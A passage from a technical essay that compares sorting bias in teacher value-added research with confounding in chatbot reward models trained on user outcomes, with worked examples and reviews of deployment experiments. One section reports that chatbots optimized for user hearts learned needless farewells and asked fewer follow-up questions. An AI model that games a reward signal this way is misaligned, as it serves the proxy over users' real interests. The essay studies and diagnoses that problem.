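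Leaving out teachers who moved up from the grade below removes most of the association with prior scores, and what remains is not statistically significant. The slope for current scores stays between 0.92 and 0.97. If better-prepared students had been raising the slope, it should have fallen when the association disappeared. This is Chetty and colleagues' strongest evidence, but it is less decisive than it looks, because the standard errors for current scores range from 0.034 to 0.069 and the estimate clearly differs from the expected one only in the last row.

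Results elsewhere are similar but not quite as clear. In North Carolina, leaving out the teachers who moved up reduced the association from 0.144 to 0.08, and adding a constant for each school, year and subject reduced it to 0.05, which is not significant. The slope for current scores was 1.00 after the first step and 1.03 after the second. In Los Angeles, Bacher-Hicks and colleagues took the same two steps, which reduced the association from 0.268 to 0.178 and then to 0.105. It remained significant until they excluded every teacher who had ever changed grades within a school, which reduced it to 0.049. Their slope for current scores never differed significantly from 1.

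Rothstein answers with a finding that shared test data cannot explain, because it relies on student traits rather than test scores. He predicted students' results from traits such as race, gender, poverty and disability. When a grade's staff improved, its students' predicted results improved too (slope 0.035, standard error 0.009). Chetty and colleagues reply that the effect is small and that they found no similar effect in New York using parents' income and other facts from tax records. Rothstein also found no effect in North Carolina when he used parents' education alone.

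When Rothstein puts the unscored teachers' classes back, the slope for demographic traits falls from 0.035 to 0.001. Schools therefore don't seem to get more advantaged students when they get better teachers. The remaining students only look more advantaged because some classes are missing from the averages. Rothstein himself concludes that the placebo test fails mostly because of the dropped classes, rather than because teachers choose improving schools. However, even in grades with no missing teachers, controlling for prior scores lowers his slope by about as much as it does in the whole sample. Chetty and colleagues cite this against his explanation, and it suggests that the dropped classes are not the full explanation.

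### What divides the two sides

The effect of controlling for prior scores comes down to one unknown. Let $\psi$ be the share of the difference in prior scores that carries over to this year's results. The corrected slope in North Carolina is then

$$\lambda = 1.030 - 0.144\,\psi$$

If the differences are temporary luck, $\psi$ is 0 and the slope stays at 1.030. If they are as lasting as ordinary differences between students, $\psi$ is 0.675 and the slope is 0.933. Chetty and colleagues remark that this arithmetic reproduces the drop Rothstein found when he added the control. A regression control works this way whatever caused the differences, so the match is not evidence for either side. Using gains instead of scores amounts to setting $\psi$ to 1, which is probably too high even if Rothstein is right about the students.

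Rothstein is most convincing on the dropped classes. Dropping them can hide the sorting that the design is supposed to reveal, and the test on demographic traits fails only when those classes are left out. Chetty and colleagues are most convincing on prior scores, because the slope barely changes when they remove the shared data. This casts doubt on Rothstein's adjusted slopes of 0.89 to 0.93 in the left column of his results. The 0.904 in the right column does not depend on prior scores, but it is somewhat too low because unscored teachers tend to resemble their colleagues. The true slope in North Carolina is probably between his preferred 0.85 and 1, and closer to 1 than he suggests.

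Each side reproduced the other's main results, so they disagree mainly about which specification to trust. That choice depends on how good the unscored teachers were and whether the differences in prior scores lasted. Nobody observed either, and more precise estimates from the same regressions would not reveal them.

Chetty and colleagues consider the gap unimportant for policy. By their reading, all three studies of staff changes agree that at least 86% of the predicted differences between teachers are real, so a district that selects teachers by their scores would get most of the improvement it expects. That is a fair conclusion about the average. It offers less comfort to a teacher near the cutoff for dismissal, since between 15% and 39% of the bottom tenth may be there by mistake even before chance plays a part. (The argument also had a life outside the journals. Chetty and Rothstein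 both testified in *Vergara v. California*, a case in which the plaintiffs argued that the least effective teachers disproportionately taught poor, minority and low-achieving students. Rothstein testified for the defense.)

The dispute over sorting extends to long-run outcomes. Chetty and colleagues found that a teacher whose value-added is one standard deviation higher raises college attendance by 0.82 percentage points. Rothstein objects that family background affects college attendance much more than it affects one year's test growth, so even mild sorting could produce such a result. In North Carolina, his corresponding estimate for plans to attend college was 0.60 points, which fell to 0.41 when he controlled for differences between teachers' students. Chetty and colleagues reply that these controls also remove some of teachers' real effect if the students who look most promising get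 the best teachers. Rothstein's estimate from staff changes fell from 0.61 to 0.41 and was no longer significant when he controlled for prior scores, but with a standard error of 0.24, it is too imprecise to show whether sorting explains the drop.

### Evidence from other places and designs

Researchers have applied the switching design, or tests like it, to other kinds of teachers and schools. Rothstein cites a 2015 study of high school teachers by Mansfield, which found a slope of 0.832 using only groups with no missing scores. If that figure is right, complete data do not always bring the slope close to 1, although they did in New York and Los Angeles. But high schools may be different, because students choose their courses, which vary in difficulty. Rothstein also cites a slope of 0.86 (standard error 0.08) from the admission lotteries in Boston. This is almost identical to his preferred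 estimate, but it is for schools rather than teachers.

Lotteries within schools avoid the problems of missing teachers and shared data, but they are too small to determine how large the bias is. The combined confidence interval from the three math experiments includes both Rothstein's preferred estimate and the New York estimate. In 2018, Blazar reviewed the experiments and the studies of staff changes and concluded that sorting does not confound the scores on average. The evidence supports that conclusion in the sense that any forecast bias is modest, but it does not rule out a bias of 15%.

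Aucejo and colleagues' 2026 study of teachers' judgments, also from North Carolina, provides another check on Rothstein's range. Leaving those judgments out of the model produces errors with about 1% of the variance of true effects in math and 3% in reading, if the errors are unrelated to teachers' quality. For even the lower end of Rothstein's range to be right, everything else that principals know but that isn't in the records would have to add at least twice as much bias as leaving out the judgments does in reading, and about eight times as much in math.

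## How a reward model learns who the user was

Economists can debate whether sorting biases a teacher's score because they know who her students were and how those students had scored before. An outcome-trained reward model often has no record of who the user was or of the user's earlier outcomes. But the prompt and the response both contain clues about the user, so the model can predict outcomes partly by inferring who the user was.

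### What the model learns

Call any lasting trait of a user that affects the outcome whatever the response, such as skill or persistence, the user type, and write it as $b$. The outcome then has the same form as a student's test score:

$$Y = \theta(x,y) + b + \varepsilon$$

Here $\theta(x,y)$ is the effect of giving response $y$ to prompt $x$. Training brings the model's predictions as close as possible to the recorded outcomes. With enough data, the best prediction is the average outcome among users who wrote that prompt and got that response:

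$$r(x,y) = \theta(x,y) + E[b \mid x,y]$$

The last term is the average type of those users, and it has two parts:

$$E[b \mid x,y] = m(x) + d(x,y)$$

The first part, $m(x)$, is the average type of everyone who writes the prompt. The second, $d(x,y)$, is how far the people who received this particular response differ from that average. When the model compares two responses to one prompt, $m(x)$ cancels:

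$$r(x,y) - r(x,y') = \theta(x,y) - \theta(x,y') + d(x,y) - d(x,y')$$

Chatbot training depends on comparisons of this kind. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the usual objective, which is to maximize the average reward minus a penalty, with weight $\tau$, for moving away from a reference chatbot $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The solution is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\tau}$$

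Adding $m(x)$ to the reward multiplies the weight of every response to the prompt by the same number, so it does not change the chatbot's behavior. A difference in $d$ between two responses changes their relative odds. If $\tau$ is 0.05 and one response's $d$ is 0.1 higher, training multiplies its odds against the other by $e^2$, or about 7, solely because of which users used to receive it.

### Experts and novices

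In the earlier example of a coding assistant, answer style had no effect on success. Suppose instead that a step-by-step answer raises everyone's success rate by 10 percentage points. Experts and novices paste in the same error message, and with a terse answer, experts still fix it 80% of the time and novices 40%. Most experts have asked for brevity in their settings, so 80% of terse answers go to experts and 80% of step-by-step answers go to novices.

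| | Terse answer | Step-by-step answer |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' success | 80% | 90% |
| Novices' success | 40% | 50% |
| Share of recipients who are experts | 80% | 20% |
| Average success in the logs | 72% | 58% |

The reward model therefore scores terse answers 14 points higher, although they are 10 points worse for every user. The share of experts is 60 percentage points higher among people who got terse answers, and experts score 40 points higher than other users given the same kind of answer, so sorting adds $0.6 \times 40 = 24$ points to the terse average.

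If the two styles are equally common, half the users are experts and overall success is 65%. Training the chatbot to answer everyone tersely lowers success to 60%, while the reward model predicts 72%. Training it to answer everyone step by step would have raised success to 70%. The predicted gain from switching from step-by-step to terse answers is 14 points and the true gain is −10, so forecast bias is $1 - (-10/14)$, or 171%. A bias above 100% means the model ranks the two styles in the wrong order.

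Much weaker sorting would also reverse the ranking. If a share $s$ of terse answers goes to experts, and the same share of step-by-step answers goes to novices, terse answers lead in the logs by

$$40(2s - 1) - 10$$

percentage points. This is positive as soon as $s$ exceeds 62.5%.

### When a response reveals the user

For two user types, Bayes' rule shows where the information comes from:

$$\frac{P(\text{expert} \mid x,y)}{P(\text{novice} \mid x,y)} = \frac{P(\text{expert} \mid x)}{P(\text{novice} \mid x)} \times \frac{P(y \mid x, \text{expert})}{P(y \mid x, \text{novice})}$$

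The first ratio on the right depends only on the prompt. The second compares how often experts and novices get this response when they write the same prompt. In the example it is 0.8/0.2, or 4.

The second ratio is 1 when a chatbot works only from text that the reward model also sees. Such a chatbot cannot treat an expert and a novice differently if they send identical text, so $d$ is zero. Schools lack this safeguard because a principal always knows things about children that the records leave out. Jin and Syrgkanis assume the safeguard holds for a single round of generation by a given model, and note that it generally fails when the interaction is repeated or adaptive.

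In real products, the response a user gets can depend on who the user is in several ways. A chatbot may use saved memories or personal settings that the reward model's data omit. Users choose between models, and experts may prefer a terse one. Some users ask for a new answer until they get one they like. A company may release a new version first to paying customers, who differ from other users.

Even with no hidden information, the reward model may not pick up everything the prompt shows about the user. Suppose jargon in a response has no effect on success, but its correlation with user type is $\rho$. Let $R$ be the reliability with which the model infers user type from the prompt, and assume that its errors are unrelated to the jargon. A linear model will still credit jargon with an effect of

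$$\frac{\rho(1-R)}{1-R\rho^2}$$

standard deviations of user type for each standard deviation of jargon. With $\rho = 0.5$, the false effect is 0.5 if the model learns nothing from the prompt, 0.125 if $R$ is 0.8, and zero only if $R$ is 1. A noisy prior score leaves part of the sorting in a teacher's value-added score for the same reason.

Information about the user changes the scores that reward models give. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) had three reward models score the same answers to 127 questions under seven conditions that differed in the user's profile. The profile explained 7% to 30% of the variance in scores. One model gave its highest scores when the user was distressed and vulnerable, while another gave its lowest.

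The paper treats any such change as a fault, on the principle that a response's quality should not depend on who reads it. This is too strict, because a step-by-step answer may be better for a novice. A change that raises or lowers the scores of all responses to a prompt equally is also harmless in training. Reward models trained on preferences have an arbitrary zero for each prompt, so scores from two models can move in opposite directions while the same response still ranks highest in both. A more informative test would score at least two responses for each profile and check whether their order changes.

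### Hearts at Meta

Han and colleagues built their reward model from an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 language model. Each training example contains up to ten turns of earlier conversation, the latest prompt, the response, and whether the user gave it a heart, but does not identify the user. Users presumably differ in how freely they give hearts, and nothing in the training adjusts for that except what the conversation shows.

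The model had an AUROC of 0.85 on 5,000 later conversations, meaning that a message with a heart had an 85% chance of scoring higher than one without. The two messages usually come from different people in different conversations, so a model could do well just by recognizing affectionate users. Suppose half of all users are experts who succeed 80% of the time, the other half are novices who succeed 40% of the time, and responses make no difference. A model that recognizes only the user type would still have an AUROC of 0.71.

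Better evidence comes from ten versions of the chatbot that Meta had already tested on randomly assigned users. Han and colleagues scored each version's responses to the same 10,000 prompts. Across versions, the average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the measured change in hearts. Using the same prompts removes $m(x)$, and random assignment removes sorting from the measured changes, much as a lottery does for teachers. But the correlation does not show whether the predicted differences are the right size, since doubling every difference would leave it unchanged.

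The published averages for the two versions that Han and colleagues optimized for hearts allow a rough check of size. The predicted rise for each is its average reward model score minus the average for the version with no weight on hearts.

| Weight on hearts | Predicted rise | Measured rise | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18% | 9.7% | 1% to 19% |
| 0.3 | 33% | 28% | 19% to 37% |

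The point estimates imply forecast bias of 45% for the first version and 14% for the second, but both confidence intervals include the prediction. The intervals are also somewhat too narrow, because Han and colleagues randomized users but calculated the margin of error as if every prompt came from a different person. If repeated prompts from the same users raise the variance by more than about 17%, the 9.7% rise is no longer statistically significant. The 28% rise would remain significant after a much larger correction.

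In principle, the reward model should not have given the chatbot's needless farewells credit for the pleasant conversations before them. Its input includes the user's last message, which shows that such a conversation is ending, and that information would cancel out when the model compares responses to the same message. In the logs, however, a farewell usually comes at the end of such a conversation, so few cases separate the effect of the word "bye" from the effect of when it is said. When one user only greeted the chatbot, the higher-scoring reply said it had been nice chatting and wished the user a wonderful day. The two versions trained for hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

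Han and colleagues recognized that the model might confuse the effect of the response with that of the rest of the conversation. To see how much this mattered, they took a public dataset with a preferred and a rejected response to each prompt, and kept one of the two at random. A reward model trained on these single responses was only 3% less accurate at choosing between pairs than one trained on the full data. This suggests that the lack of direct comparisons does little harm, but it doesn't measure the damage from sorting, because the responses were kept at random.

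Elsewhere in the project, they accounted for differences between users. When they checked whether hearts go with staying on the platform, they controlled for how many prompts a person wrote on the first day and how often that person generated images. A heart rate 10 percentage points higher on the first day went with 8% higher odds of being active in the second week, though people who already like the chatbot may both give more hearts and stay longer. They also compared results across types of conversation and found the largest increases in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The protection against sorting bias comes from comparing responses to the same prompt during training and from the randomized test at the end, since these other checks don't change how the reward model assigns credit.

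### Different aims, missing feedback and rating scales

The derivation assumes that user type raises or lowers every outcome equally. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar study a harder case, in which a user's aims shape both the prompts and the feedback. For example, people who ask about medicines may want caution, while people who ask for jokes may want boldness. Because the aim affects which response a user prefers, comparing two responses from the same person does not remove its effect. Such data include few questions about medicines from users who want boldness and few requests for jokes from users who want caution, so a reward model trained on them has to extrapolate to those users' preferences. In their experiments, ordinary reward models failed in such cases, and methods based on causal inference were more robust. They recommend targeted interventions in data collection, since observational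 data alone may lack these combinations.

Sorting, which would bias the reward model even if every user reported every outcome, is also different from selective feedback, in which some outcomes are never logged. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a user may like a response without copying it, and that people copy factual answers more readily than casual conversation. *CausalRM* (Wang, Pan and colleagues) weights each example according to how likely feedback was, to address people's tendency to give feedback mainly on responses they feel strongly about.

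Sorting bias also differs from a difference in rating scales, where one person's 60 is another's 80. In *PEBS*, Raj (2026) estimates each rater's scale and shrinks it toward the average, which reduces the error in predicting individual ratings by 8.6% but leaves the ranking of responses unchanged. Generous raters cause sorting bias only if they tend to get particular responses, and a correction that never changes the ranking cannot remove that bias.

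### "Happy Monday"

Loghmani (2025), in *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data*, tested what language models learn from outcomes affected by factors other than the text. In one example, rental listings with "affordable" in the title get more bookings because the homes are cheap. A model trained on those bookings might call a luxury riverside house affordable.

Loghmani's first experiment uses answers from Academia Stack Exchange, a site where people ask about university life and vote on the replies. Answers written on Mondays get higher scores than those written on Fridays. Questions and page views show the same pattern, so the likely cause is that more people visit early in the week. Loghmani added "Happy Monday!" to the start of every Monday answer, which gave the model a harmless phrase that was correlated with high scores.

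He first trained a small model to imitate the answers. He then trained it on 11,886 pairs of answers using direct preference optimization, which adjusts the model from the pairs without a separate reward model. Both answers in a pair were to the same question, and the higher-scoring one was marked as preferred.

| Model | Responses with "Happy" | Responses with "Monday" |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.1% | 0.1% |
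| After imitation | 13.7% | 9.1% |
| After preference training | 21.2% | 11.8% |

Imitation roughly reproduced the share of answers written on a Monday, about one in seven. Preference training then raised the use of "Happy" by more than half, although the signal was weak. In pairs with exactly one Monday answer, that answer won 52% of the time (958 wins and 887 losses). Comparing answers to the same question did not prevent the problem, because the two answers could come from different days.

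The experiment demonstrates well that training can amplify a slight imbalance, but part of the increase may have another cause. "Happy" rose by 7.5 percentage points and "Monday" by only 2.7, so much of the rise in "Happy" did not come from the full phrase. Preference training may also exaggerate some common openings regardless of the votes. Attaching a similar phrase to a random seventh of the answers would show how large this effect is.

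### Headlines with and without experiments

Loghmani next asked whether logged outcomes are still useful despite this problem. The news site Upworthy had published data on thousands of experiments in which it showed different headlines for the same story to randomly chosen visitors. He trained one set of models on pairs of headlines from these experiments and another set on one randomly chosen headline per experiment, as if the site had logged only the click rate of the headline it used.

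He then tested both on 8,387 new pairs from the experiments, in which the better headline was known. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the largest model scored 0.82 when trained on experiments and 0.74 when trained on logged click rates, so logged outcomes were quite informative. Larger models did better with both kinds of data, but the gap between the two stayed about the same.

The gap may have causes other than confounding. The models trained on logs learned from 7,285 headlines, about 26% as many as the others. They also had to predict each headline's click rate separately, whereas the others learned directly from comparisons, and only from pairs with a statistically significant difference. Separating these causes would require a comparison with equal amounts of data.

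The models' best regularization penalties, which discourage a model from relying on weak patterns, are more direct evidence of confounding. For the largest model, the best penalty was 18,000 when tested on logged headlines held back from training, but 50,000 when tested on the randomized pairs. Click rates varied by month in the same way in the training and held-out headlines, so a model that learned the monthly pattern did better on the held-out headlines without being better at choosing headlines. Teachers' scores have the same weakness, since they predict results in ordinary years well even if they partly reflect sorting.

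The prompt included each story's date, so in theory the effect of the month belongs to $m(x)$ and should cancel in a comparison between two headlines for the same story. The stronger penalty still helped, which suggests that the models had not cleanly separated the effect of the month from the effect of the headline.

### Giving the model the confounder, or subtracting it

If a developer knows what is distorting the outcomes, the obvious remedy is to add it to the model's input. Loghmani tested this in a simulation with sports headlines, where he could set the true effects himself. The quality of a headline was its sentiment $s$, from negative to positive, and its performance also depended on the popularity $p$ of the team:

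$$\text{performance} = s + 0.1\,p + \text{noise}$$

In one scenario, popularity depended only on the team's region. In the other, it also fell steeply as sentiment rose, as when bad news draws a crowd:

$$p = \text{region} - 10.5\,s + \text{noise}$$

Substituting this into the first equation gives

$$\text{performance} = -0.05\,s + 0.1 \times \text{region} + \text{noise}$$

so happier headlines appear to do slightly worse, although their true effect is strongly positive. Loghmani trained reward models on this performance in several ways, optimized a headline writer against each one, and measured the average sentiment of 3,000 new headlines. Before the optimization it was 0.48.

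| What the reward model learned from | Popularity unrelated to sentiment | Popularity tied to sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| True sentiment plus noise | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Performance | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| Performance, with popularity stated in the text | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| Performance, with popularity as a separate input | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Performance minus the estimated effect of popularity | 0.84 | 0.85 |

When popularity was unrelated to sentiment, every method worked at least moderately well, though the writer trained on raw performance also learned to mention popular teams. It named East Coast teams about 1,190 times, compared with 466 for the writer trained on sentiment plus noise. When popularity was correlated with sentiment, giving the model the confounder barely helped, but subtracting the confounder's effect worked almost as well as having the true sentiment.

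The model failed even though an ordinary regression that controls for popularity should find the right answer, since happier headlines do better among those with equal popularity. In this scenario, popularity and sentiment have a strong negative correlation, so once the model has popularity, the text adds little to its predictions. The model made only one pass through about 10,000 examples, which was probably too little to learn what the text does add.

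Subtraction avoids this by working in two steps. Loghmani first estimated the effect of popularity from changes in popularity unrelated to the headline's sentiment. This is the instrumental variables method, which Kane and colleagues used when students left their assigned class. Loghmani then removed that effect from the outcome and trained the reward model on what was left. Chetty and colleagues' adjustment for students' traits follows similar logic.

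The result depends on a good estimate in the first step. If the estimated effect of popularity is $\hat\alpha$ instead of the true 0.1, the apparent effect of sentiment after subtraction is

$$1 - 10.5\,(0.1 - \hat\alpha)$$

An estimate of 0.08 leaves 79% of the true effect, and one of 0.05 leaves 48%. This scenario is extreme, and such errors would matter less if the confounder were more weakly linked to quality.

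The method also needs a record of the confounder, and Loghmani assumes that the confounder's effect simply adds to the text's effect. A rental site records prices, but a chat log usually doesn't record a user's skill or persistence, so the developer in the expert and novice example couldn't subtract their effects.

### Biased logs or a small experiment

Developers can also avoid sorting by assigning models to users at random, but such experiments tend to be small. Jin and Syrgkanis prove that developers can use a randomized experiment to estimate how well each model in it would serve users in general, if they can also rerun each model on stored prompts. The proof's assumptions include the one about single-round generation. Logs can make the estimate more precise, but they cannot replace the experiment.

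Precision can still matter more than bias when the experiment is very small. In one of their benchmarks, 20 language models summarized 48 news articles, and simulated users of four types chose between the models. The researchers measured the shortfall between the language model recommended for each article and the best one, on a scale from 0 to 1. With 2,000 logged outcomes, the shortfall was 0.0128 for a reward model trained only on logs. It was larger, at 0.0170, for one trained on 20 randomized outcomes, and slightly smaller, at 0.0121, for one trained on 200.

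Sorting did little harm here partly because none of the four types of user was more successful than the rest regardless of what it read. They differed in the weights they gave to faithfulness, coverage, clarity and conciseness. In the expert and novice example, one type is more successful regardless of what it reads, and a large log would almost always rank the two styles wrongly. A randomized comparison would rank them correctly about 75% of the time with 20 users per style, and 95% of the time with about 120.

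## Applying the tests to logged AI conversations

In the logs from the expert and novice example, terse answers succeed 14 percentage points more often than step-by-step answers, although step-by-step answers are 10 points better for everyone. Each of the economists' three tests could detect this bias. Nobody appears to have published a trial of all three on chat logs, so the procedures here are extrapolated from the school studies, and their numbers come from the invented example.

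### Effects on the past

Rothstein looked for effects of fifth-grade teachers on fourth-grade gains. A chatbot developer can similarly look for effects of today's response style on the same users' outcomes in an earlier session. This works best if everyone got the same response style in the earlier session, for instance because the product had only one at the time.

Suppose that style was terse, so 80% of experts and 40% of novices succeeded. The developer then groups users by the style they get today.

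| | Users who get terse answers today | Users who get step-by-step answers today |
|---|---|---|
| Share who are experts | 80% | 20% |
| Success in the earlier session | 72% | 48% |
| Success today | 72% | 58% |

Users who get terse answers today had a past success rate 24 points higher than other users. Today's answers can't have affected past success, so the gap must come from which users get terse answers. This sorting biases today's comparison by the same 24 points. Subtracting the earlier gap from today's 14-point gap gives the correct effect, 14 − 24 = −10 points. Economists call this method difference in differences.

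The two figures match because experts have the same advantage in both sessions. In general,

$$\text{false effect on the past} = \Delta q \times G_{\text{past}}, \qquad \text{bias today} = \Delta q \times G_{\text{today}}$$

where $\Delta q$ is the difference in the share of experts between the two groups (here 0.6) and $G$ is the gap in success between experts and novices who get the same answer. If the earlier tasks were so easy that 95% of experts and 85% of novices succeeded, the false effect would be only 6 points, while today's bias would still be 24. Sorting on something new may not show up at all. A user with a deadline may ask for short answers and also give up sooner, and last month's results would not reveal it. The future-teacher test has the same blind spot for a child who discovers a love of reading over the summer.

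Saved settings cause a different problem, because someone who gets terse answers today probably had the same setting last month. If every user got the same style in both sessions, the earlier gap is 14 points, the same as today's, because both equal the 24 points of sorting minus the real 10-point disadvantage of terse answers. Subtracting the earlier gap from today's gives zero, and the developer wrongly concludes that style doesn't matter.

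A reward model can also fail this test without being biased. Suppose the product chooses the style itself, and gives step-by-step answers to 80% of the users who failed last time and 20% of those who succeeded. Among users who now get terse answers, 86% succeeded last time, compared with 27% of the others, a false effect of 58 points. But one result is a weak indicator of expertise, so the bias in the raw comparison of current results is only about 10 points. Controlling for the last result reduces the bias to zero, because the style is random among users with the same last result. Goldhaber and Chaplin's example of a principal who assigns students to classes by prior score works the same way.

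A developer who controls for the last result should therefore run the test on an older session and compare users with the same last result. In this example there would be no gap. A gap would mean that the style depends on a factor the last result does not capture, and the developer would still have to check whether that factor affects today's success.

If each outcome is a single success or failure, controlling for earlier outcomes helps less than it does in schools. In the example, chance accounts for 83% of the variance in the result of one session, compared with 14% in Rothstein's reading scores. The table shows how much bias remains after the developer controls for each user's average result in earlier sessions, using the original example, in which users' own settings decide the style. It assumes everyone got the same kind of answer in those earlier sessions.

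| Earlier sessions per user | Remaining bias, in points |
|---|---|
| 0 | 24 |
| 1 | 21 |
| 10 | 11 |
| 50 | 3 |

The developer needs 11 earlier sessions per user before the comparison even ranks the two styles correctly.

The same problem can arise with simulated users. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) examines experiments in which language models play people with specified traits. The model fills in the unspecified traits, and the treatment under test can change what it fills in. For example, a jargon-heavy answer might lead the model to play a more expert user than a plain answer would, so the two answers are in effect tested on different people. The paper uses negative control outcomes, which the treatment cannot affect, to detect this shift, and specifies more of the user's traits to reduce it.

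### Drawing responses at random

For a lottery, the chatbot writes two or more candidate answers to each prompt in a small share of its traffic, and a random number decides which one the user sees. The developer then regresses the outcome on the predicted reward:

$$Y_i = a + \lambda\,\big[r(x_i,y_i) - \bar r(x_i)\big] + \text{error}$$

Here $\bar r(x_i)$ is the average predicted reward of the candidates for that prompt. Subtracting it prevents the reward model from doing well in the regression because it detects easy prompts or capable users. In the school lotteries, the constant for each group of teachers served the same purpose.

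In the example, the reward model predicts 72% success for terse answers and 58% for step-by-step answers. Under random assignment, the true rates are 60% and 70%, so the slope is

$$\lambda = \frac{70 - 60}{58 - 72} \approx -0.71$$

This slope corresponds to the forecast bias of 171% calculated earlier for this example. With 1,000 users per style, its standard error is 0.15. About 2,300 per style would match the precision of the three school lotteries in math combined. The reward model's predictions differ by 14 points here, and if they differed by only one point, the same precision would take about 450,000 users per style. A developer can run the test with fewer users by choosing candidates whose predicted rewards are far apart, but the slope then describes large differences, and training often compares small ones.

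Like the students, users can also abandon their random assignment by asking for another answer or switching to another model. The analysis should again group them by the answer they were first assigned. Some outcomes, such as passing an exam, depend on many answers, so the developer has to randomly assign each user one answer style for the whole course.

### Comparing users before and after a release

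A new version of a chatbot changes the mix of responses much as a staff change alters the teaching in a grade. Suppose a release raises the share of step-by-step answers by 20 points among both types of user, from 20% to 40% for experts and from 80% to 100% for novices. The reward model predicts that overall success will fall by

$$0.2 \times 14 = 2.8$$

points. It actually rises by 0.2 × 10 = 2 points. The slope is 2/(−2.8), or −0.71, the same as in the lottery.

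The developer must average over all users, including those who still get terse answers. Comparing people who chose the new version with people who kept the old one would reintroduce sorting bias, as comparing classrooms within a grade would.

This design fails if the mix of users changes along with the release. Suppose the new version attracts beginners. If experts fall from 50% to 44% of users, overall success stays the same and the slope is zero. If they fall to about 31%, success falls by 4.4 points, exactly as the reward model predicts, and a model that ranks the styles backwards appears to have no forecast bias. The developer can check for such a shift by comparing the success of pre-release and post-release users in earlier sessions. But this check misses new users, who have no earlier sessions and are the most likely source of the shift. Following only people who used both versions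 would keep the mix fixed, but would leave out anyone who quit because of the new version.

A release can also change more than the model's responses. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (Gong, Liggett and colleagues, 2026) reports randomized experiments on a Microsoft product that suggests code as programmers type. A new model alone increased dismissed suggestions per user by 12%. The same model combined with changes to the software that displays suggestions reduced them by 10%. Both results are barely significant at the 5% level, and neither is significant after correcting for the 12 outcomes in each experiment. In another comparison with the model held fixed, hiding suggestions the user had already ignored reduced dismissals by 22%. Someone who only compared dismissals before and after a release would have attributed the display's effect to the model.

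As with teachers' scores, the reward model's training data must also exclude the periods that the developer compares.

If the company first gives the new version to a random half of its users, none of these shifts matters except display changes that only the new version gets. The before-and-after design is therefore mainly useful for old releases that nobody randomized.

### What live experiments have found

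Random assignment is much easier in software than in schools, where principals have to cooperate. Companies already run experiments on tens of thousands of customers or more, and some have compared the results with predictions made beforehand.

Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, trained a reward model on click rates. Advertisers often try several texts for one ad while keeping the image and the target audience the same. They paired such texts and marked the one with the higher click rate as preferred, so that the reward model would not score a text higher because its image was attractive. A model trained to predict each text's click rate separately was worse at ranking similar texts.

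The pairs may still contain some sorting. Meta's delivery system favors the texts that perform best, and if it also shows different texts to different people, the audiences for two texts in a pair differ slightly. The live experiment avoids this problem. Over 10 weeks, 34,849 American advertisers had access either to a writing tool trained with the reward model or to one trained to imitate curated ads. Click rates were 6.7% higher with the reward-trained tool (p = 0.03). Its users also created 18.5% more variations of their ads, so some of the increase may come from giving the delivery system more texts to choose from. Jiang and colleagues show that training on this reward model was useful, but they do not compare the increase with the model's predictions, so their result does not measure forecast bias.

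The most detailed comparison of predictions with live results comes from another team at Meta. In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on logs to predict from a conversation and the response whether the user will return within six hours. An outcome-trained reward model would be built the same way, but Meta uses the predictions to decide which versions of its assistant to test, not to train it. Each version answers the same 4,832 prompts, and the team compares its average classifier score with the current version's. The live outcome is users' engagement over seven days.

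The team also built an adjusted prediction, which combines the classifier's score with three other facts known before the experiment, including whether the new version's underlying model is in a higher, lower or equal capability tier. They fitted the formula to earlier experiments, then applied it unchanged to 13 later ones with 203 comparisons between versions. The table counts clear predictions, those whose margin of error excluded zero.

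| Comparisons | Prediction | Clear predictions | Correct | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models in different tiers (57) | Classifier alone | 54 | 1 | 53 |
| Models in different tiers (57) | Adjusted | 55 | 55 | 0 |
| Models in the same tier (146) | Classifier alone | 50 | 23 | 0 |
| Models in the same tier (146) | Adjusted | 54 | 25 | 0 |

In the remaining cases, the live experiment found no significant effect. The comparisons are not independent, because many of them share a control group.

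When the models came from different tiers, the classifier was almost always wrong about the direction, as the reward model is in the expert and novice example. The adjusted prediction was always right, but mostly because its formula included the model's tier. In the first five experiments, all 22 errors returned when the researchers removed the tier, whereas removing the classifier's score, which is based on the responses, changed none of the 22 correct predictions.

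Li and colleagues do not explain the reversal. Sorting could have caused it if people who return often anyway had tended to get the kind of response that one tier produces. But the classifier also predicts a different outcome from the one the experiments measured, and its predictions may have been wrong for responses unlike those in its training data. The classifier's record within a tier is more relevant to training, which usually compares responses from one model. It never got the direction wrong there, but fewer than half of its clear predictions matched a significant live effect.

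The adjustment resembles the way Angrist and colleagues used admission lotteries to correct school scores. A developer can use past experiments to learn a score's typical errors and correct later predictions for them.

### Correlations across experiments

Companies often report how well a score correlates with live results across many versions, and these correlations vary widely. Han and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 for hearts, but they had only ten versions of the chatbot, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99. Gong and colleagues compared five benchmarks with 20 live experiments on Copilot and found no significant correlations after adjusting for the number of comparisons. One benchmark score rose with the number of suggestions users saw, but also with the number they dismissed, so it may mostly have measured how often the model made suggestions. The benchmarks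 may have done worse partly because they were not models trained on outcomes.

Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, explains why such correlations are hard to interpret. The problem he studies, at Spotify, is whether a company can release a change because of its score alone, without a live experiment. Noise in the scores and in the experiments weakens the correlation, much as noise in raw class averages flattens a regression. The observed squared correlation is approximately

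$$\kappa_S \times \kappa_Y \times R^2$$

where $R^2$ is the true squared correlation between a change's effect on the score and its effect on users, and the two $\kappa$ terms are the reliabilities of the score and the experiment. With reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, a true value of 0.6 appears as 0.24. A developer who knows the margins of error can correct for this.

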